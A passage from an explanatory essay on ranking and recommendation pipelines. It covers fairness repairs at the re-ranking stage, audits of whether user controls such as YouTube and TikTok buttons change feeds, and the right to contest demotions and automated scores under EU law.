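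Each of their test questions has two correct answers, a man and a woman, and the right response is "both". Disparity is the share of answers that name only the man minus the share that name only the woman. Overall, it averaged almost exactly zero, but the language model favored men on questions about actors and filmmakers and women on questions about human rights. Ignoring direction, the average disparity across the nine topics was 1.7 percentage points.

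To correct a topic, Park and colleagues gave the language model one retrieved document at a time and sampled five answers from each. If the system had been favoring men on that topic, they trained the re-ranker to prefer documents that led the model to name the woman, with a penalty for moving too far from its original scores. Average disparity fell by 51%, from 1.69 points to 0.83, and accuracy went from 55.1% to 55.2%. On a second set of questions, not used for training, disparity fell by 40% and accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.2%. Disparity fell by 31% to 33% when they substituted another re-ranker or language model.

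Simpler late repairs did worse. Balancing the five chosen documents by gender raised the disparity on the first set of questions to 1.93 points, probably because it mostly swapped documents about people other than the two candidates. On the second set it lowered the disparity, but by less than the trained re-rankers did. A single re-ranker for all nine topics did not help on the first set, because it pushed most topics in the same direction whether or not they needed it.

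The experiment gives only mild support to the worry about harming retrieval. When Park and colleagues retrained the retriever separately for each topic, disparity fell to 1.18 points, a smaller improvement than the re-ranker's, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The setting also favored a late repair. Even before any correction, the articles about both candidates reached the final five documents between 81% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the topic and the gender, so changing retrieval could add little.

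Park and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento, who showed that a system can fail a standard of group fairness even when each of its components meets it. The shuffled lists that favored producer J went wrong in much the same way. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no point in making every component fair separately, and that an engineer can correct one component by watching the final output.

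Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also put the control in the re-ranker. They estimate how far the answers lean toward one group as

$$R = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + L$$

where $E_p$ is the average lean of the documents in position *p*, $w_p$ is the influence of that position on the language model, and *L* is the model's own lean when it has no documents. They find the weights by trying many combinations of documents, and then choose the most relevant documents that keep the predicted *R* close to zero. The formula predicted the lean of untried combinations in 17 of 24 settings. A re-ranker can therefore offset a bias that it did not cause, including one in the language model that comes after it. But their software searches each group's documents separately, so the re-ranker always has both kinds to choose from.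 Zhao and colleagues say that the method needs enough documents from each group, and the separate searches are a change to retrieval.

### Judging a late repair by a fixed standard

A late repair can also look better than it is if the operator changes the standard along the way. FACTER, a system that Fayyazi and colleagues proposed in 2025, monitors a language model that recommends films. It scores each recommendation on a combination of how inaccurate it is and how much it differs from those for similar users of another gender, age or occupation, and flags a violation when the score exceeds a threshold. After repeated violations, it adds instructions to the model's prompt about what to avoid. Each violation also raises the threshold 5% of the way toward the offending score, so the next recommendation has to score higher to be flagged.

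Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, rebuilt the system and counted violations by both its moving threshold and the original fixed one. On MovieLens, the model had about 43 violations without any fairness measures. With FACTER, it had 9 by the moving threshold and 35 by the fixed one. On Amazon film reviews, it had 3 by the moving threshold and 111 by the fixed one, slightly more than the 108 without FACTER. When the model only had to order a fixed pool of 40 candidates, a single standing instruction to be fair did about as well as FACTER.

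The reproduction has gaps because the published description and code left out some details, and the demographic labels on the Amazon data are synthetic. The effect of the moving threshold is still clear. An operator could honestly report a fall from 43 violations to 9 when most of the drop came from a change in how violations were counted. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues also guaranteed that their pools contained relevant items, and they warn that real retrieval may not do this for every group.

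### What filters do well

All of these experiments concern items that get too little exposure. When the complaint is that an item should not be in the list, a late filter is usually the right tool. None of the experiments tested removal, but it requires only that the system recognize the item, and the next candidate takes its place. One rule at the end of the pipeline catches a recalled product or a deleted post whichever retrieval method brought it in, and it takes effect on the next request without retraining. If the rule removes an item by mistake, correcting the item's label lets it back in.

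A late filter works less well when unwanted items take up much of the pool. Suppose a fraudulent seller posts 400 copies of a listing for walking boots, and all of them get into a pool of 1,000. The filter removes the copies, so the shopper never sees them. But the ranker has only 600 listings to choose from, because the copies kept out the 400 honest ones that retrieval would have placed next. Most of those were probably weak matches, but if retrieval ranks boots poorly, some were better than what the shopper saw. Deleting the copies from the corpus would open their places to other listings, so the operator should do that as well and use the filter in the meantime.

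### How clicks can bring the problem back

Many recommenders learn from what people click, and people can click only on what the system shows them. Out of 200 small sellers with equally good boots, retrieval might admit only the 20 that have had clicks before. If the operator adds a rule that small sellers must get 30% of the exposure, the re-ranker can meet it with those 20. Shoppers click on them, so when the operator next trains the retrieval model, the 20 have new clicks, the other 180 still have none, and retrieval picks the same 20 again. A monthly report would show small sellers getting 30% of the exposure, while 180 of the 200 get none.

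The late rule helps the 20, whose new clicks may lead the model to rank them higher without the rule. It may help them less than it should if it puts them low on the page, where fewer people look. Engineers can correct for this by dividing clicks by exposure. A listing with 8 clicks in first place stays at 8, while one with 3 clicks in tenth place, where exposure is 0.29, rises to about 10 and overtakes it. This correction doesn't help the 180, which have no clicks or exposure. The operator has to show some of them to people first, for example by reserving an occasional place for listings that retrieval would otherwise skip.

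Past data can also mislead an operator deciding whether a repair works. In one simulation, Mansoury and colleagues changed the highest ratings of the most popular items to the lowest. Exposure became more equal, but accuracy fell. They suggest the loss may not be real, because the ratings they used to measure accuracy also favored popular items. Similarly, a marketplace that tests a new retrieval model against last year's clicks could reject the model because it finds sellers whom last year's shoppers never saw.

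Mansoury and colleagues describe popularity reinforcing itself in this way, but they trained each model only once. None of the other experiments tested a late repair over repeated rounds of training either, so they cannot show how quickly its effect would fade.

### A test for choosing the stage

The operator, or an auditor with access to its records, can take a sample of requests and go through these steps.

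1. Establish whether the complaint is about something present or something missing. If an item should not be there, filter it out, and also delete it from the corpus if there are enough like it to crowd the pool.
2. If something is missing, count the acceptable candidates in the pool and work out the best order for them. If the item is not in the pool, or the group's ceiling is below its target, change retrieval or the corpus.
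3. If the pools are adequate request by request, count how often each item enters one. Weighting by rarity can compensate for moderate differences, but not for items that never enter.
4. Try a late repair and an upstream repair on the same requests. Compare the final lists topic by topic, using a standard set in advance, and record how much relevance each repair costs.
5. If the late repair wins, switch it off for a small share of requests after the next round of training. If the old problem is still there, keep the repair running and start work on retrieval.

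The second step needs a target, which can't be determined by arithmetic alone. Samuel and colleagues set theirs by giving equal weight to a group's share of the relevant articles and its share of the world's population, and they note that another definition might have changed their results. The choice of target can also determine which stage has to change. With ten places on the page and one small seller in the pool, the re-ranker can meet a target of 20% but not 25%, so an operator that would rather not change retrieval has a reason to argue for 20%.

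## Testing whether user controls change the list

Operators can repair a pipeline for everybody at once, but they also give each reader some controls, such as a list of her supposed interests or a button that hides a post. In principle, these let her change future lists without complaining to anyone. Outsiders can often run experiments to find out whether a control does this.

### The stage that each control touches

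The limit on late repairs applies to users too, so a control that acts after retrieval can't bring in anything that retrieval missed.

| Control | Where it acts | Can it bring in something that retrieval missed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one post | The finished list, and perhaps the data from which the model learns | Not directly |
| Muting a word | The candidate pool | No |
| Choosing another ranker | The order of the pool | Only if the new ranker has its own retrieval |
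| Editing inferred interests | The operator's profile of the user | Only if retrieval uses the profile |
| Choosing another source | The corpus or retrieval | Yes |

When someone hides a post, she can see it disappear, but she can't see whether the operator also treats the tap as a sign that she wants fewer posts like it. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that platforms rarely document exactly what such controls do or offer an easy way to check that they worked.

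Choosing another ranker may change the list less than people expect. When the Glasgow participants switched to "AI-Powered Ranking", they got the keyword search's first 100 results in a new order, so a famous doctor whom the keyword search had missed would still not have appeared.

Edits to a user's interests are the hardest control to trace to a particular stage, because an operator can use the same profile for retrieval, ranking or both. If only the ranker uses it, a user who adds "beekeeping" will get only the beekeeping posts that retrieval picked, and there may be none.

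### What any action could achieve

Researchers can also ask whether anything a user could do would bring a given item into her list. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, call the item reachable if the answer is yes. Let $\mathbf{r}_u$ be the ratings that user *u* has given, $\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{r}_u)$ all the rating histories that the site's controls would let her turn them into, and $\pi(\mathbf{r})$ the list that the system recommends to someone with ratings $\mathbf{r}$. Item *i* is reachable for her if

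$$i \in \pi(\mathbf{r}) \quad \text{for some } \mathbf{r} \in \mathcal{M}(\mathbf{r}_u)$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ depends on the interface. One site may let people change old ratings, while another lets them react only to the next few recommendations. Dean and colleagues define a user's recourse as the percentage of unseen items she can reach, a much narrower concept than the power to have a system changed. They define availability as the percentage of items that at least one user can reach.

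An invented example shows how an item can be out of every user's reach. A film app gives each film a comedy number and a horror number, and gives each user two numbers, *c* and *h*, for how much she likes comedy and horror. A film's score for her is *c* times its comedy number plus *h* times its horror number, and the app shows her the film with the highest score. She has not seen any of these four films.

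| Film | Comedy | Horror | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad comedy | 4 | 0 | 4*c* |
| Slasher | 0 | 4 | 4*h* |
| Horror comedy | 1 | 1 | *c* + *h* |
| Nature documentary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For someone who likes both genres equally (*c* = *h* = 1), the horror comedy scores 2, while the broad comedy and the slasher each score 4. No other values of *c* and *h* put the horror comedy first. It beats those two films only if *c* + *h* is greater than both 4*c* and 4*h*. Adding the two conditions gives 2(*c* + *h*) > 4(*c* + *h*), which is true only if *c* + *h* is negative, and then the horror comedy scores below the documentary's 0. The user could therefore change every rating she has ever given and still not get the horror comedy. If the app showed two films, someone with *c* = 1 and *h* = 0 would see it in second place.

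When a list has one slot, an item is available only if its numbers are not a weighted average of the other items' numbers. Here, a quarter of the broad comedy's numbers, a quarter of the slasher's and half of the documentary's add up to exactly (1, 1), so an item with those numbers is unavailable.

Dean and colleagues audited recommenders of this type, trained on about 10 million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. When the model described each film by 16 numbers, about 60% of the films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% were. These figures are lower bounds, because the audit tried only one set of tastes for each film. The films that failed the test had fewer and lower ratings, so a system could keep an unpopular film unpopular by never recommending it.

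The larger models also require more from the user. She can be sure of reaching every available film if she can change as many sufficiently different ratings as there are numbers representing each film in the model. With 512 numbers per film, that means 512 ratings, and few people have rated that many films. When Dean and colleagues let users react to only five new films, users could reach more films with the smaller models. They could also reach slightly more when the five films were chosen at random than when they were the five the model predicted they would like best.

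Many recommenders choose partly at random, so Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, replaced the yes-or-no question with the highest probability that a user can achieve:

$$\rho^*(u,i) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_u} P(\text{system recommends } i \text{ to } u \text{ after action } a)$$

where $\mathcal{A}_u$ is the set of actions open to her. Dividing this by the probability when she does nothing special gives the lift. If a song has a 1% chance of coming up and the most she can do is raise that to 5%, the lift is 5.

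Curmei and colleagues tested two kinds of model on MovieLens: the type that Dean and colleagues had audited, and one that predicts a user's rating of a film from her ratings of similar films. With the second, users gained little by reacting to the films due to be recommended next, because those films resembled each other. Changing old ratings worked better. Films with high average ratings also kept their advantage under this model. The rank correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of being recommended was 0.95 by default, and 0.94 if every user did all she could to get the film recommended. For the first type of model, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.57.

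They also proved that adding one number to each film's description can make every film reachable for a user who can change enough ratings, without changing any prediction. The proof assumes that users can give any number as a rating, which no site allows. But it weakens an operator's claim that some items have to stay out of reach for the sake of accuracy.

These results describe the best case because they assume the user knows exactly which ratings to change. The models also score every item, whereas a ranker in a real pipeline scores only the items that retrieval passes to it. Later, *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) extended the idea with a measure of stability, which is how far other people's behavior can alter a user's recommendations. For *AutoLike* (2025), researchers steered TikTok's live feed toward a chosen topic or mood by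 liking matching videos. However, 1,000 videos took at least eight hours, and TikTok sometimes blocked the accounts as suspected bots. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, used software agents to test how well recommenders respond to explicit guidance, and found that niche items were persistently hard to steer.

### Testing a button

An outsider can test whether a button changes a video feed, without seeing any code, by using two accounts with the same history. She presses the button on every video about one topic in the first account but not in the second, and counts the videos on that topic in both feeds before and after. She needs the second account because feeds change anyway, and because skipping a video is itself a signal to the ranking system.

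The best-known results come from *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla study of YouTube's controls. Its data came from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The researchers analyzed more than half a billion recommendations from December 2021 to June 2022, according to Screen Rant. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Excluding a channel probably worked best because it names an exact source, while the system has to infer from the other three what the user disliked.

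The newest audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found a button that works much better. The researchers ran TikTok's app on simulated Android phones and copied an account's viewing history to new accounts by replaying the messages the app had sent to TikTok's servers. The copies then got about as many cooking videos as the original, so the researchers could give several accounts the same past and have each behave differently.

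In each run, an account first searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching only those on the topic. Videos on the topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped every video, the share was 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the other two topics. In a preliminary test on cooking, the researchers then had pairs of copied accounts go through 200 more videos each.

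| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history of watching cooking videos. The full experiment had five runs on each of the three topics. The button worked better than skipping in ten runs and about as well in the other five. The accounts in those runs watched each video before rejecting it, so the button had to outweigh a sign of interest.

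Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the effect lasts. After 200 videos, one account in each pair started watching videos on the topic again, while its twin kept rejecting them. The researchers counted a "relapse" if the first account then got significantly more of these videos.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
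| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A gambler who has rejected betting videos and then watches a few in a weak moment could get many more. But someone who rejected cooking videos and has since changed her mind would want the feed to respond. TikTok could tell the two apart by asking users how long a rejection should last. Few of the cues that Guo and Wei collected made this clear.

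The test accounts behaved more consistently than real users do. They rejected every video on the topic and never liked a video or followed anyone. TikTok puts "Not Interested" in the Share menu or behind a long press, and a real user who finds it might try it three times, see another recipe and conclude that it doesn't work. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants reported marking posts as "Not interested", more than reported using any other explicit control. One said she used it less because it had stopped closely related recommendations but not somewhat related ones.

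Persistent use of the button may explain part of the gap between the two audits. The drop from 16% to 4.75% is about 70%, compared with the 11% that Mozilla measured for YouTube's button of the same name. The platforms, years and measures differ, but Mozilla also studied real people, who presumably pressed the button only occasionally.

Audits also go out of date. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers reran earlier tests after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Their analysis of data obtained under European privacy law also suggested that TikTok's recommender may ignore explicit actions in some test set-ups. An auditor who finds that a button does nothing should therefore check whether the platform counted the taps.

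### Controls that do nothing

Asking people whether a control works cannot replace these tests. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues showed people a social media feed with settings, some of which were fake. One slider labeled as a popularity setting put posts in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a setting did something unexpected, they often blamed themselves.

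Vaccaro revisited the experiment with Hsu and other researchers. They showed 762 American adults a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some participants had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by number of likes, some had a fake slider that showed a random slice of the feed, and others had a button that only swapped the first two threads.

The fake slider in the original study had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but this time the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Hsu and colleagues suspected that including people who did not use Twitter had hidden the effect, so they ran follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, and again found very little. One remaining explanation is that people in the original study saw only ten posts unless they moved the slider, so even a random slider gave them more to read, while in the new version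 they could scroll to see more.

There is little evidence that operators can win users over with fake buttons, but users' satisfaction still doesn't show whether a button works. Participants felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied whether the slider they used was real or fake. The sliders changed the feed at once, whereas a button such as "See less like this" changes it later and for an unknown time, so its users have even less evidence of whether it works.

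### Stating interests in words

The newest controls let people tell a recommender what they want. *SteerEval* (2026) covers systems that keep a plain-language profile of each user, which the user can edit to correct a mistake, add a new interest or set a long-term goal.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, argue that such a request should reach retrieval. If a language model only reorders a small set of items that the system has already chosen, the set may contain little of what the user asked for. But asking a language model about every item in a large corpus would take far too long. Carroll and colleagues had one judge how well films matched a wide range of simulated requests, and collected 220,000 such examples. They used these to train smaller models that turn requests and films into embeddings, so that a request can quickly pull matching films out of the whole collection.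 The system then adds the match to its usual score:

$$\text{score} = \text{usual score} + w \times \text{match with the request}$$

The operator chooses *w*, the weight given to the user's request, just as X chooses how much a reply counts. In Carroll and colleagues' examples, *w* is 0.995 and the user has no viewing history, so the list depends almost entirely on the request. A request for films with a green ogre returned two *Shrek* films, then *Kung Fu Panda*. A platform could offer the same text box with *w* near zero, and users would have trouble telling that their requests had little effect.

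In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt significantly more in control with this method than with traditional controls. They were also more satisfied and engaged no less. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few people's feelings of control. Carroll and colleagues also ran a reachability test, which is less likely to mislead. It picks two MovieLens users at random and measures how closely the first user's recommendations can be made to resemble the second's, using either genre and decade filters alone or filters plus requests. They report that the method gave fine-grained control across many kinds of request.

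Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature lets people choose topics of interest, based on their activity in the app, instead of entering free text. Instagram extended it to the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). But users can't ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month, Instagram was testing more features, which left some of users' biggest requests unmet (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*).

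A topic setting could affect which posts the system retrieves or only their final order. Researchers could find out by copying an account, adding an obscure subject to one copy and comparing the feeds. If posts on that subject soon appear only in that copy's feed, the setting almost certainly affects retrieval. The test would be less conclusive with a popular subject, because the system probably retrieves posts about it anyway.

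TikTok also has blunter tools, which let people refresh the For You feed or filter out videos by keyword. A keyword filter can only remove videos, just as muting a word on X only removes posts. X's "not interested" option could do more, because X's ranker subtracts points from posts that it predicts the reader will reject. But this only changes the order of posts, unless X also uses "not interested" taps to choose which posts to rank.

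### Choosing another source

Users get more control from feeds run by people outside the platform. On the social network Bluesky, anyone can create a custom feed. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains that when a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. The feed's operator therefore chooses which posts to consider and how to rank them. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) mentions one feed based on the user's likes and another that collects popular posts from her network. Users can subscribe to several feeds and switch between them.

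*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) argues that Bluesky's custom feeds are the first outside ranking services for feeds to come into wide use. Bluesky's web app has no tool for building them, and third-party tools such as SkyFeed hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. Most of the feeds match keywords, which makes them easy to understand, but like the marketplace's word matching, they miss relevant posts that use other words.

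A user who dislikes a custom feed can switch to another, but the feed's creator doesn't have to explain why a post is missing. Researchers also know little about who creates these feeds and how they maintain them. If a tool that hosts thousands of feeds closed, their readers would have to find others.

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option not based on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. It does not specify how that option should choose or order items. A platform could offer posts from followed accounts with the newest first, or a list of whatever is popular in the user's country. Either one changes which items are eligible as well as their order. The first would help a small account that has followers, and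 the second would probably make it hard to find. Article 38 does not require companies to publish how many people choose the option, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it matters in practice.

### Few users and strong defaults

The usual objection to relying on controls is that few people use them, and Carroll and colleagues cite research that found this for controls such as "See less often" buttons. In the main experiment by Hsu and colleagues, only about 30% of the people given a slider used it. Among the Twitter users, who were all looking at their own feeds, over 60% did, but they had come to take part in a study and the slider was on the screen. On a real platform, the default ranking determines most of what most people see.

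Suppose 5% of a platform's users press a button that removes half of the betting videos from their feeds. If those users had been seeing as many betting videos as everyone else, the number shown across the platform falls by 2.5%. Changing the default ranking to remove 10% of betting videos from every feed has four times the effect and requires no action from users. A regulator concerned about the public as a whole should therefore start with the defaults.

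But the 5% may include most of the people trying to stop gambling, and for them halving the number is worth more than cutting it by a tenth. No default suits both them and the people who enjoy betting videos. Low use can also result from weak controls, as with the interviewee who used "Not interested" less after it disappointed her. An operator that cites low use as a reason not to improve a button may be overlooking that the button's weakness caused the low use.

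An operator can measure how much people use a button and how it affects their feeds by moving it to a prominent place for a random half of users and leaving it in the menu for the rest. The difference in use shows how much the menu placement reduced use, and the difference between the two groups' feeds shows what the extra use changed. Comparing people who press the button with people who don't wouldn't isolate its effect, because those who press it were probably unhappier with their feeds to begin with.

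All of these controls belong to readers. A shopper can ask for different boots, but the seller of the rainproof shoes can't change the shopper's settings, and a job applicant can't change a recruiter's.

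## Testing whether an appeal is heard and reaches the cause

The seller of the rainproof shoes and the job applicant have no settings to adjust, so they have to get someone else to change the result. Many operators offer a form for this. An outsider can check six things, in order, to judge whether the form is worth filling in.

1. Notice: does the person learn that something happened to her?
2. Standing: does the procedure accept complaints from someone in her position?
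3. Authority: does the complaint reach a reviewer who can overturn the result?
4. Deadline: does the answer come while it still matters?
5. Remedy: does winning give her back what she lost?
6. Correction: does anyone then fix the data, label or model that caused the mistake?

The order matters because an early failure makes the later items useless. For example, even an excellent reviewer can't help someone who never learned there was anything to complain about.

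Researchers call the ability to challenge an algorithm's decision contestability, and they disagree about what it involves. In 2019 the Australian government proposed it as a principle of AI ethics and asked for comments. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analyzed the 65 submissions that discussed it. The respondents agreed that contestability should protect individuals, and they expected it to need the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. Those processes suit a loan refusal better than a search result, because a loan officer makes a specific decision and notifies the applicant, while no one at an online marketplace decides where a particular product ranks.

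### Finding out that there is something to appeal

Appeals often fail before anyone considers them. Lyons and colleagues cite reports that US states broke their duty of due process when they used algorithms, in some cases by not telling people about a decision. They also describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Many of the 230 who had appealed against a platform's moderation had trouble with the process, such as finding no instructions or getting no reply.

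Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts an item because it considers the item illegal or contrary to its terms must send the person who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the law or rule the platform applied, whether it used automated means, and how to appeal. Demotion counts as a restriction, and the Act's preamble mentions shadowbanning. But Article 17 doesn't cover items demoted for other reasons, so two people whose items rank equally low can have different rights.

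| Why few people see the item | Does the platform owe a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|
| The platform removed it as illegal | Yes |
| The platform demoted it for breaking a rule on hate speech | Yes |
| The platform hid it as deceptive bulk advertising | No, the Act exempts this |
| The ranker predicted that few people would like it | No |
| Retrieval missed it | No |

The last two rows cover most of what a ranking system does. The shopper's search for walking boots left out 999,990 of a million listings. Explaining each omission would take almost a million notices per search, so the law could hardly require it. A record that sellers can look up when they suspect a problem would be more practical. Google's URL Inspection tool provides such a record for the corpus and X's "Under the Hood" file provides one for labels, but neither covers items missed at retrieval.

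The platform also has some influence over which row applies. X, for instance, can attribute a reduction in reach to quality ranking instead of a rule violation. A user who thinks X penalized her for a post can dispute this explanation only if she learns that her reach has fallen.

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher in technology law, used X to criticize an EU proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material. X's automated systems flagged the post, apparently because of its subject, and X made his account harder to find. X did not notify him, and he learned of the restriction from other users. He then sued Twitter's Irish company, which operates X in Europe.

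In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in two cases for Mekić, whose account X had demoted. In one, it found that X had broken the Digital Services Act by giving him no proper statement of reasons and no effective way to reach a human being. It also found it unfair to consumers that X reserved the right to limit a paid service without giving reasons. Mekić, who paid for a subscription, won less than €2 in compensation. In the other case, under data protection law, the court treated the demotion as an automated decision that significantly affected him, since he used the account for his work. It ordered X to explain the decision and set a daily penalty for failing to do so.

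The rulings show that a court can treat a hidden demotion as a decision even if the platform never announced it. But Mekić's case took attentive followers, knowledge of the law and a willingness to go to court over a subscription worth a few euros a month. Most people whose reach fell would blame the post. And since X had acted on a suspected violation, the rulings don't help someone whose posts rank low because the model predicts that people will find them boring.

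### When an early score is the decision

When one company computes a score and another acts on it, each can refer complaints to the other. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies the estimate to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

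The argument mattered because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them on the basis of consent or a contract, the person has a right to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would owe the woman an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it to her.

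Ranking pipelines have the same structure, often inside a single company. Suppose hiring software scores 800 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 40 applications and interviews eight people. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it interviewed, but the score alone eliminated the 760 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened. Under the Court's reasoning, they have a good argument that the software made the decision. A regulator could test this by counting how often recruiters open files from below the cut-off. If they never do, they are drawing on the score as strongly as possible.

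The Court ruled only on a probability calculated about a person, and did not have to consider a retrieval step that merely compares the words in a CV with those in an advertisement. Article 22 also protects people, not listings, so it offers little to a company selling shoes. The effect must also be significant. Losing a job opportunity probably qualifies, but having a holiday photograph ranked low probably does not.

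A right to contest is of little use to someone who can't tell what went wrong. In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

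The Court tied the explanation to its purpose of letting the person express a view and contest the decision. For a ranked list, this suggests the explanation should include the cut-off, which would help Amara more than the employer's formula would.

An explanation of what would have changed the result resembles algorithmic recourse and carries the same risk. As Lyons and colleagues note, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano have pointed out that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the decision was correct. Suppose an applicant has six years of experience, but the CV reader recorded only one. If she learns only that five more years would have put her on the shortlist, she may go and get them. If she also learns that the system counted one year, she can see the error. So the explanation has to include the data the system used as well as the data that would have changed the outcome.

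### Who hears the complaint

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People can complain when a platform restricts their own posts or leaves up a post they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and platforms may not decide complaints by automation alone.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports, from the Commission's review of the Act's first two years, that users contested 165 million moderation decisions in this way and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Complaints therefore do change many results. The 30% figure does not measure how often platforms are wrong, because it covers only decisions that users contested. It also does not separate reversals made by a person from automated ones. In January 2026,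 a European Parliament question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), asked the Commission how it enforces the ban on purely automated answers.

A human reviewer can take part in a decision without having any real influence on it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court found the review little more than symbolic.

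Experimental evidence suggests that people tend to follow a ranking even when they have the authority to depart from it. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people screened résumés with the help of a simulated AI. Working alone, or with an AI that had no racial preference, they chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. These participants were not reviewing complaints, however. A reviewer on appeal knows that somebody disputes the result, which may be one reason reversals are much more common on appeal.

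The best evidence on how independent reviewers treat automated decisions comes from the out-of-court dispute bodies that Article 21 created. National regulators certify these bodies, users choose among them, and the platform pays most of the costs. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes received and about 10,300 decisions made from April 2025 to March 2026.

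| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Got no content from the platform and found for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where its staff could look at the content. The rate was 52% for posts the platform had removed and 63% for posts it had left up. These cases come from people who cared enough to go to an outside body, so the error rate across all moderation is surely lower. The centre also has some reason to please users, because users choose it and platforms pay for it. But it upheld the platform in the other 41% of cases, so it does not simply side with whoever complains.

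Users won 88% of the time when the table's defaults are added to its reviewed cases, but a default win can be empty because nobody independent looked at the post or the account. Users with suspended accounts fared worst. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them.

Standing is also an obstacle. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the reports of five out-of-court bodies. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, the Berlin body, and the rest work for a company that sells moderation software. They therefore have an interest in the system's success, but the figures they report are unflattering. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of them because the dispute fell outside Article 21. The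 Hungarian body rejected cases in which a platform had suspended an account after a hacking incident, because it could not identify a distinct decision to challenge. The seller of the rainproof shoes would face the same objection.

Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demoted posts and accounts in March 2026, the last month its report covers, so there are no results to judge this route by yet. People still cannot bring a dispute about an ordinary low rank.

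### Late answers and ignored ones

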